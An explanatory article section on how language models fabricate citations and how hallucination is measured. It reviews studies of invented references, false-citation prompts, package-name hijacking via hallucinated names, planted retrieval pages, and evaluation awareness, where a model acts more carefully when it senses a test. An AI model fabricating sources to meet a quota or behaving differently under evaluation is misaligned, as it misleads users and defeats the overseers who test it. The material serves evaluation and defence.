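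The assistant is right to leave out the citation here if it says why. Citing the wrong section is mostly a nuisance, because a resident who reads the rest of By-law 22 will find the right one.

### The format is easier to learn than the facts

A reference to a journal article gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and often a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article online. Models see many references in training and learn this format well, including which surnames and journals tend to go with which subject. But an article's volume and page numbers are arbitrary facts, like a person's birthday, and a model has little chance to learn them if hardly anyone has cited the article. On a thinly covered subject, a model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference to a work that doesn't exist.

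Asking for a set number of sources can make this worse. A request for 20 studies may be for more than the model has learned, or more than exist. The honest reply is then a shorter list with an explanation, but that doesn't meet the request, and the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe favours filling the list with guesses. Human raters who don't look up the references also have no reason to prefer the shorter list.

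### Six literature reviews by GPT-4o

AI models seem to invent more sources when the subject is obscure. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations from peer-reviewed sources. GPT-4o wrote a general review and a review of digital treatments for each of three mental disorders. Of these, researchers have studied major depression heavily, binge eating disorder less, and body dysmorphic disorder least.

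The researchers then looked up all 176 citations by hand. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of them (20%), and 64 of the other 141 contained at least one error. In total, 99 of the 176 (56%) were fabricated or contained errors, somewhat less than the "nearly two-thirds" in the paper's abstract.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Real citations with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
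| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 41 of 64 |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 26 of 43 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 10 of 34 |

Over both reviews, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. In its reviews of digital treatments, GPT-4o gave 13 real citations for each of the two less-studied disorders. It also gave 11 fabricated citations for binge eating disorder, making 24 in total, and four for body dysmorphic disorder, making 17, short of the 20 it had been told to give. These counts suggest that the model ran out of works it had learned and made up the rest to reach the quota, although two reviews are too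 few to establish this.

A narrow question doesn't necessarily produce worse references than a broad one. The overall difference between the general reviews (17% of references fabricated) and the specialised ones (24%) could easily be due to chance. Linardon and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which McGowan and others questioned Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Bard got none of its ten references right on a broad question about hallucinations in schizophrenia. On a narrower question, all five of its references led to real papers with matching titles, though it gave the wrong authors.

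The difference between disorders is also less certain than it appears from the paper's statistics. The tests treat the 176 citations as independent, but they come from only six replies. A model predicts each reference from the text so far, so one fabricated reference may make another more likely. Running each prompt 20 times would give a much better estimate.

GPT-4o seems to have reproduced some of the real citations almost perfectly and others very badly. The year was wrong in 23% of them, the volume in 30% and the DOI in 38%. If errors in the eight details that the researchers checked had been independent, only about 10% of the real citations would have been entirely correct, but 55% were.

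### Newer models without web access

Newer models still fabricate references when they cannot search for them. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three models on ten topics in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions). In March 2026, they turned off web browsing, asked each model for exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later, and told it not to fabricate any.

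| Model | Any error, including fabrication | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The instructions conflict if a model hasn't learned ten suitable papers, because it can't supply ten references without making some up. The date limit probably made this conflict more common, since recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

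Obscurity alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten references on persistently high pressure inside the skull, while Grok-4 fabricated none. Grok-4 fabricated nine references on the use of several brain monitors at once, and GPT-5.3 fabricated six. Each result comes from a single reply, so a different run might have produced a different pattern.

It is hard to tell how much models have improved at this. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 subjects, and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-5.3's 27% is higher than GPT-4's figure, but recent work on brain monitoring is a much harder subject than the ones Walters and Wilder used. Theirs were typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose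 of Stonehenge.

A model can also avoid fabricating references by giving fewer of them. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026), which tested the models on a common skin condition, Claude gave no specific references for 70% of questions. The other two models consistently gave references, but the fabricated share ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek. Claude's approach is safer but less useful to a patient who wants to read more, since papers on rosacea do exist. DeepSeek's results also suggest that its low fabrication rate in neurocritical care may not carry over to other subjects.

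Another medical test attracted more attention but offers less evidence about references. Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also asked for scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots refused to answer only twice, and the researchers rated half of the 250 answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The median score for the completeness of the references was 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list.

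*BMJ Open* published these results in 2026, but the researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. A reference to a real paper can also be incomplete, so a completeness score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the works were invented.

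### With search, the cited works usually exist

Giving a model web search should greatly reduce fabricated citations, because the model or ordinary software copies each title and address from a real page that the system has fetched. But search can replace a fabricated citation with a real one that doesn't support the claim.

A model asked for sources may find nothing that answers the question and cite the closest page instead. It may also write a claim it learned in training and then attach a page on the same subject. Or it may cite a page that supports only part of the sentence. For example, if the model writes that "the penalty is £35 under By-law 14" and links to the council's page of penalties, the page may confirm the £35 but not mention any by-law.

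In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026), four chatbots, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fabricated no sources but sometimes gave broken or irrelevant links. This fits the expected shift away from fabrication, though models would probably invent less about this vaccine anyway because it is well covered.

A larger test used questions about current events, which usually require a search. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to study ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary from one of the participants, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses, serious sourcing problems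 in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. At least 11% of responses therefore had a serious sourcing problem but no major inaccuracy, and a reader who checked only whether those answers were true could have missed the sourcing problem.

The 31% combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it doesn't measure how often citations fail to support a claim. Gemini also raised the average rate of significant problems, which appeared in 76% of its responses, largely because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 35%.

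The EBU reports some improvement over an earlier BBC study from the same year. Advanced Television still quoted the EBU's figures in July 2026, in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but all four companies have since changed their products. To measure how search changes citation errors, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, then classify every citation. Comparing medical references from one test with news answers from another gives only a rough idea of the effect.

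### False citations in the prompt

A user can also attach a false citation to a claim, and this can make a model more likely to go along with it. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, built a dataset called FalseCite to test this. It has about 82,000 false claims, of which 47,000 come from a fact-checking dataset and 35,000 from wrong answers to science exam questions. Each claim appears in three versions:

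1. **No citation.** The false claim appears alone, such as "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998."
2. **Random citation.** A phrase such as "Researchers from … found that" attributes the claim to a source picked at random.
3. **Matched citation.** The source suits the subject. The researchers chose it by comparing embeddings, much as the council's search compares a question with its passages. For the band, the result was "Experts at PopCulture.com".

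GPT-4.1 then judged whether the tested model's response was a hallucination.

| Version of the claim | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 62.5% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| Random citation | 77.9% | 53.3% | 63.6% |
| Matched citation | 70.8% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was the least likely to hallucinate without a citation, but its hallucination rate more than doubled with one. Random citations caused slightly more hallucinations than matched ones even on GPT-4o-mini, though the gap was smaller than for the other models. These results don't really support Mao and colleagues' suggestion that plausible citations work better on more capable models.

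The main weakness is the judge, GPT-4.1, which was right only 75.2% of the time on HaluEval, a separate test of spotting hallucinations. It also had no web access, so it couldn't check whether a source had ever published the claim. Random mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between the three versions, so they wouldn't explain a jump of almost 40 percentage points. Mistakes that depend on the citation are a bigger concern. Mao and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 let a false claim pass when its citation looked plausible but marked a response with an implausible citation as a hallucination, which could explain why random citations appear to do more harm than matched ones.

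A citation in FalseCite is also just the name of an organisation, with no title or link, and all three models tested are old. The broad result still seems believable, because in the *Lancet Digital Health* study an appeal to a senior clinician made models more likely to accept false medical claims. If a student pastes a fabricated reference from one chatbot into a new chat and asks for more detail on the finding, the reference could therefore make the second model more likely to accept the finding.

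### What happens when nobody checks

Fabricated citations, and real ones that don't support the claim, do the most harm when readers don't look them up. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from a 2026 Reuters Institute survey that only 4% of respondents always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, only about 10% of whom use chatbots for news in a given week, so the share of regular users who click could be much higher. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, gives a figure of only one in four for ChatGPT users.

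Citations may affect trust even among people who don't open them. In another article for the trade magazine Press Gazette, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), Reeves reports on a survey that linked trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. If people judge an answer by the name of its source, an irrelevant article from a trusted newspaper could make a false answer more convincing. A survey is weak evidence for this, but an experiment could test it by showing readers the same answer with relevant citations, irrelevant ones or none, and comparing how much they trust it.

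Professional publication doesn't guarantee that somebody has checked the work. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, published on the technology site TechRadar in June 2026, Hale wrote that the consultancy's report was full of AI hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations are becoming more common. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for detecting AI-written text. A consultancy's clients may be especially likely to rely on its references, since they are paying for research they don't want to do themselves.

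Courts may uncover a larger share of fabricated citations than other institutions do, because opposing lawyers usually have a reason to check them. They want to show that the cases cited against them don't apply, and if ChatGPT invented one, as in the court example that OWASP gives, they may discover that it doesn't exist. A high count of fabricated citations in court therefore wouldn't show that lawyers are unusually careless. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to attribute to AI, because lawyers have always overstated what precedents support.

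### Invented software packages

Coding assistants often recommend packages, which are ready-made code that programmers can download from a public registry. A package name is a kind of reference, and a model can invent one as easily as it can invent an article. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else. But public registries typically let anyone claim an unused name, and OWASP describes an attack that exploits this, in which someone registers a malicious package under a name that coding assistants keep inventing. The package may include some working features to avoid suspicion.

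The attack depends on models repeating the same mistake. Suppose an assistant recommends the same invented package in one of every 500 replies to a common question, and 100,000 programmers ask that question. About 200 of them will see the name. If the assistant invented a different name each time, the attacker would have to register 200 packages to reach the same people. Coding agents that install packages without asking make the attack easier, because no programmer has a chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

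Checking that the package exists protects the programmer only until the attacker registers the name, after which the check gives false reassurance. Checking how long the package has existed and who maintains it would be more useful, though a patient attacker can wait for the package to age. A company can go further and let its programmers install only packages from an approved list, much as the council can control which pages enter its assistant's index.

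### How to check a citation

It makes sense to check first whether the cited work exists, then whether its details match the citation, and finally whether the relevant passage supports the claim. Each check takes more effort than the one before, and the later checks are unnecessary if the work doesn't exist.

To check whether a cited work exists, software can look up its DOI or search for its title in databases such as PubMed and Crossref. Finding a match is quick, but confirming that none exists can take much longer. Linardon and colleagues searched Google Scholar for each citation, then for the authors and the title separately, then repeated the process in other databases. If they still found nothing, they checked the journal issue where the article should have appeared.

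A fabricated citation can have a working link. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its 35 fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A program that checked only whether the links worked would have accepted those 21 citations.

A missing identifier is a mild warning sign that a reference is fabricated. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of fabricated references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others. That works out to about 45% of references without an identifier being fabricated, compared with about 20% of those with one. It therefore makes sense to check references without identifiers early, but the rest still need checking.

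Software can compare a citation's title, authors, year and journal with the database record, but it shouldn't reject the citation over a single mismatch. Among GPT-4o's citations, 51 real works had a wrong DOI, as did all 33 fabricated works that included a DOI. Rejecting every citation with a wrong DOI would have discarded more real works than fabricated ones. When a DOI is wrong, the software should search for the title and correct the DOI if it finds the article.

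Even people don't always agree on these first two checks. Seifi and Seyfi had two experts score each reference as accurate, slightly wrong, seriously wrong or fabricated, without knowing which model had produced it. The experts agreed on 286 of the 300 references (95.3%). If a citation has the right authors but the wrong title and year, one person might call it a badly garbled reference to a real paper and another might call it fabricated. Studies that classify such citations differently will report different fabrication rates for the same list.

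Checking whether a source supports a claim means finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. The comparison has to include any qualifications, since a study of 12 patients doesn't support a claim about everyone with the disease. BMJ Group says only 30–50% of published studies are open access or otherwise publicly available, so a program may be able to read just the abstract.

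A model judge can do this comparison cheaply, but when most citations are sound, many of its warnings can be false alarms. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time, close to GPT-4.1's 75.2% on HaluEval, and checks 200 citations, 20 of which don't support their claims. It would catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag 45 of the 180 sound ones, so three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. HaluEval tests a different task, and a newer judge given the right passage would probably do better. At 95% accuracy, it would catch 19 and wrongly flag nine, and a person could review those 28 warnings in an afternoon.

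The council can avoid the first two checks almost entirely by not letting the model write references. The model would pick one of the passages that the search returned, and ordinary software would add the document's title and link from the index. The model then couldn't cite a by-law that isn't in the collection, and the details would be right as long as the index is. It could still pick the wrong passage, so the council could require it to copy out the sentence it relies on and have software confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the document. A resident who asks about the £35 penalty and sees a sentence about dogs could then tell that something is wrong without opening By-law 14.

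## How are these failures measured, and what do the scores leave out?

Before the council puts its assistant online, it needs to know how often residents will get unsupported answers. It can't learn this from published scores, which are based on other documents and other people's questions. The council can build its own test, and the decisions this involves also explain why published scores are hard to compare.

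The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out three steps: identify the risks and set a passing mark, run the tests, and assess the results. IMDA based the guidelines partly on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. OWASP is also developing an *AI Testing Guide*, which it still classes as an incubator project.

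IMDA rejects a universal passing mark, because a medical diagnosis app needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry service. Even a single assistant may need different passing marks for different topics. The council could tolerate a few wrong answers about library opening hours but hardly any about penalties.

### Building the test

For the council, the work might go like this:

1. Define the failure. A reply fails if it states something as fact that the council's documents don't support, even if it happens to be true.
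2. Write trick questions, and match each one with a similar but sound control question.
3. Freeze the documents, because the right answers change if somebody updates a policy halfway through. To test a planted page, add it to a second copy of the collection and ask the same questions of both copies.
4. Ask every question several times, each time in a new chat, because replies vary.
5. Write the grading rules, then grade the replies without knowing which version of the assistant produced them.
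6. Have staff grade a random sample without seeing the first set of grades, and compare the two.

In this table of trick and control questions, assume that the documents answer every control question.

| Trick question | Control question | What the trick question lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "When did the council stop charging pensioners for permits?" | "When did the council stop issuing paper permits?" | A true premise |
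| "Can I use my permit on a hire car while mine is being repaired?" | "Can I move my permit to a new car when I sell mine?" | An answer in the documents |
| "Which by-law sets the £35 penalty for an expired permit?" | "Which by-law bans parking on the seafront?" | A by-law number in the documents |

The council can give a point for each pair only if both replies are right, so an assistant that rejected everything would get no points. MultiHoax lacks this safeguard, and BullshitBench v2 seems to lack it too, since Arena mentions no control questions for it.

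Asking the same question five times doesn't replace asking more questions. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* questions, the standard error that comes from the choice of questions is about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

GPT-5.4's score of 48% on BullshitBench has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The model could easily have scored anywhere from 38% to 58% on another 100 questions of the same kind, so the drop from 48% to 37% between two of Google's Gemini models may be partly chance. With 3,000 questions, the standard error would be under 1 point.

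### Which part went wrong?

Output testing, as IMDA calls it, means asking the application questions and grading its replies without examining how it works inside. Component testing examines the parts, such as the search. For example, the council could also record which passages the assistant received when a resident asked how much a resident's permit costs.

| Did the search return the right policy? | Reply | Fault |
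|---|---|---|
| Yes | £60 | None |
| Yes | £45 | The model misread or ignored the policy. |
| No | £45 | The search missed the policy, and the model guessed. |
| No | £60 | The same two faults, but the guess was right. |

A test that checked only whether the price was correct would pass the last reply. But the record of passages shows that the assistant got the price right by luck and that the search needs improvement.

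In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to locate faults within the model. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and each item is meant to provoke one kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Items | How the items try to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 2,078 | Ask about invented things, private information or recent news |
| Wrong knowledge | 1,933 | Ask about common misconceptions or things with confusingly similar names |
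| Faulty reasoning | 2,995 | Put the necessary facts in the prompt |
| Ignored instructions | 2,442 | Require a particular length, format or language |

Of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average failure rate across the four kinds, at 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3%. The models differed a lot in reasoning and wrong knowledge, but most had fairly low error rates on missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues also tried changing the number of worked examples in the prompt, training a model to follow instructions, and training it on reasoning problems. None of these reliably helped with all four kinds of failure, so a developer who fixes one should retest the others.

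The diagnosis depends on how accurately the items are labeled. The missing-knowledge group includes items from SciQ and PubMedQA, two established sets of science and medical questions. A model may have learned some of those answers, so if it gets one wrong, missing knowledge may not be the reason. PRISM also counts every lost mark as "hallucination", even when the reply is just too long or in the wrong language. An accurate 210-word reply to a request for 200 words contains no unsupported claim, so PRISM's 13.9% isn't comparable with a hallucination rate from most other tests.

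### Three error rates from the same answers

Two tests could mark the same answers wrong and still report very different hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 hard questions on law, health, software and other subjects. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

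A model judge sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. If *C*, *P*, *I* and *A* are the percentages in each group, then

accuracy = *C*

hallucination rate = *I* / (*P* + *I* + *A*)

net score = *C* − *I*

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, not by the number of all questions. Multiplying the rate by (100% − accuracy) gives the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

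The table does this for five models on the first version of the test. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for the two Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). For Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, and the other two figures can be calculated from these two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
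|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | about 62% | 24% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |

Haiku and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions, although Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. Haiku abstained on most of the many questions it couldn't answer, whereas Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the few it couldn't. (Artificial Analysis changed its model judge between these tests, so small differences mean little.)

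A user who receives an answer might care more about a third rate, the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and about a quarter of those attempts were wrong. More than half of Haiku's attempts were wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no additional mistakes. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 50 questions it didn't get right, which is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it still gets the same 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

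Fable 5.1 answered correctly more often than Fable 5, but it also gave wrong answers more often. Both rates rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed the same. Someone could truthfully cite either increase alone to promote the newer model or criticize it.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, leaves out the ones that had become too easy, and isn't directly comparable with the first. In early November, the results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranked Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at 68%, with a net score of 46, which means it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about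 5% wrongly.

So for every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56.5 |
| 1 (the net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point, which would give the two models about the same score. The last row is probably the most relevant for a council that cares a lot about wrong fees.

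The hallucination rate alone can favour models that answer very few questions. In September 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' page for the first version, was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. A model that always abstained would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, though it would now be far behind the leaders.

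### The price of suspicion

An assistant's false alarms matter more when false premises are rare. Suppose 2% of residents' questions contain a false premise, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 20 have a false premise, and it flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 sound questions, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are right.

In general, if a share π of questions has a false premise, and the assistant flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

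share of flags that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

A test with equal numbers of trick and control questions hides this problem. With 500 of each, the same assistant would flag 450 trick questions and 50 controls, so 90% of its flags would be right. That share is higher than it would be for residents' questions because false premises are 25 times as common in the test.

Compare it with a milder assistant that flags 60% of false premises and 1% of sound questions.

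| Out of 1,000 questions | False premises flagged | False premises missed | Sound questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious assistant | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| Milder assistant | 12 | 8 | about 10 |

The suspicious assistant corrects six more residents but wrongly challenges about 88 more, so it is the better choice only if missing a false premise does at least about 15 times as much harm as wrongly challenging a sound question. Missing one probably isn't that harmful when the question is about parking permits, but it easily could be when a patient wrongly believes that an advanced cancer is untreatable.

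The council also needs a large number of control questions. If the assistant flags none of 100 controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 29 of the 980 sound questions, more than the 18 false premises it catches. To show that the rate is below 1%, the council would need about 300 controls with no false alarms.

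### Who grades the answers?

Reading thousands of replies is expensive, so most large tests use model judges. The three judges on BullshitBench agree roughly 80% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but judges can agree a lot by chance when most replies fall into one category. Suppose two judges each rate 80% of a weak model's replies red, 10% amber and 10% green, completely at random. They would still agree on

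0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%

of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve. Here it is (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.41, which most researchers would call moderate. The categories are less lopsided for stronger models, so the same 80% would mean more there.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top-scoring model, is also one of the three judges. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from developers whose models scored lower. Arena averages the three judges' grades, which limits how much any judge could raise its own score. Even if Sonnet 4.6 had rated all its own replies green, the other two judges would have had to average about 86% for its score to reach 91%. That 86% is still well above the 78% scored by the best model from another developer. Averaging doesn't help if all three judges make the same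 mistake, which may well happen if they all favour blunt rejections.

Judges can also distort a rate without favouring anyone. Suppose 5% of the council assistant's replies are unsupported, and a judge classifies 90% of both supported and unsupported replies correctly. The judge will report a rate of

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

which is nearly three times the true figure. If the council knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can reverse the calculation: (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. This is why staff need to grade a sample themselves, and why they should count the two kinds of error separately. The correction stops working if the judge's errors depend on something else, such as whether a reply contains a plausible citation.

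Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because it matched human grading better than three alternatives, including GPT-5. Some of their grading instructions are odd. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28. These cases probably affect all models about equally, and they matter less for ranking models than for measuring an exact rate.

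Changing the judge can also change a model's score, even when the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the judge for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Whose questions, and under what conditions?

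Researchers often build tests from questions that models got wrong, as Zhu and colleagues did for *Cancer-Myth*. This can exaggerate failure even on those questions. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 questions wrong 30% of the time, at random. A researcher asks each question once and keeps the 300 or so that the model got wrong. The model scored 0% on those, but it would get about 70% right if asked again. Researchers should therefore rerun the chosen questions before reporting a score.

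A model that helps build a test may have an advantage on it. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write, filter and revise their questions, and they acknowledge that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models.

Test conditions also differ from everyday use. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Few users tell a chatbot this, so models may guess more in ordinary chats. The prompt also looks like an exam. If a model has learned to be more careful when it detects signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its score will make it look safer than it is. The council could check for this by putting the same false premise in a bare test question and in a rambling message written in the style of a real resident. A difference in the answers would show that the bare question was a poor guide to how the model responds to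 residents, but it wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, because length and wording also affect answers.

Arena publishes all 100 BullshitBench questions, so a later model could score well because the questions were in its training data. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of its first set and removed those 600 questions from the new version. It also compares scores on the new public and private questions. At the launch in October, the average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points, with a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the two sets were about equally hard before developers had much chance to train on the public one. If models later do noticeably better on the public questions, that will be a sign that those questions have entered training data. The average difference is a better check for this than the correlation, which could stay high even if every model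 gained 10 points on the public set.

Another problem is that developers can choose which of their own test results to publish. Outside testers reduce this problem but may still depend on the developer for early access. Artificial Analysis, for example, evaluated Fable 5.1 before its release, in cooperation with Anthropic. Its results also don't describe a single model, because Anthropic's system passes requests that trigger its safety filters to an older Claude model. The older model produced about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, the system passed on requests in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Testing the whole system is useful to customers, who will use it in the same form, but less useful to researchers who want to know what one model has learned.

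Results also go out of date quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the first version of the test. Memorising the published questions can't explain most of this rise. Only 600 questions, a tenth of the test, were published, so a model that started at 4.8 and learned all 600 answers would have gained less than 10 points. Many of the attacks on retrieval targeted even older models, and the only way to find out whether those attacks still work is to run them again.

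### What a high attack success rate means

When researchers report that an attack succeeds 90% of the time, somebody who repeats it under the same conditions can expect it to work. A developer whose system meets those conditions shouldn't rely on the model to resist. To turn the figure into an error rate for ordinary residents, the council would need two further numbers:

share of answers affected = (share of questions that attackers target) × (share of those where the attack reaches the model) × (success rate once it does)

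Suppose attackers target one question in 1,000, get a planted page into the search results for a fifth of those, and succeed 90% of the time when the page appears. They would then affect 0.018% of answers, or fewer than two in 10,000. For most real systems, nobody has published the first two rates.

A low attack success rate is also limited evidence that a defence works, because it covers only the attacks that researchers tried. The TRIS filters, for example, became much less effective when the attacker paraphrased the question. Attackers can read about a defence and adapt to it, so a fair test has to let the simulated attacker do the same.

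To estimate how often the replies make unsupported claims in everyday use, the council should take a random sample of real questions and check the replies against the documents. If staff check 500 replies and find no unsupported claims, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. But they could easily miss the effect of a planted page. If a page corrupts one answer in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that the 500 replies include a corrupted one. Staff would be much more likely to find the planted parking page by asking "How do I renew my permit?" themselves, in several wordings, whenever somebody adds a document to the collection.
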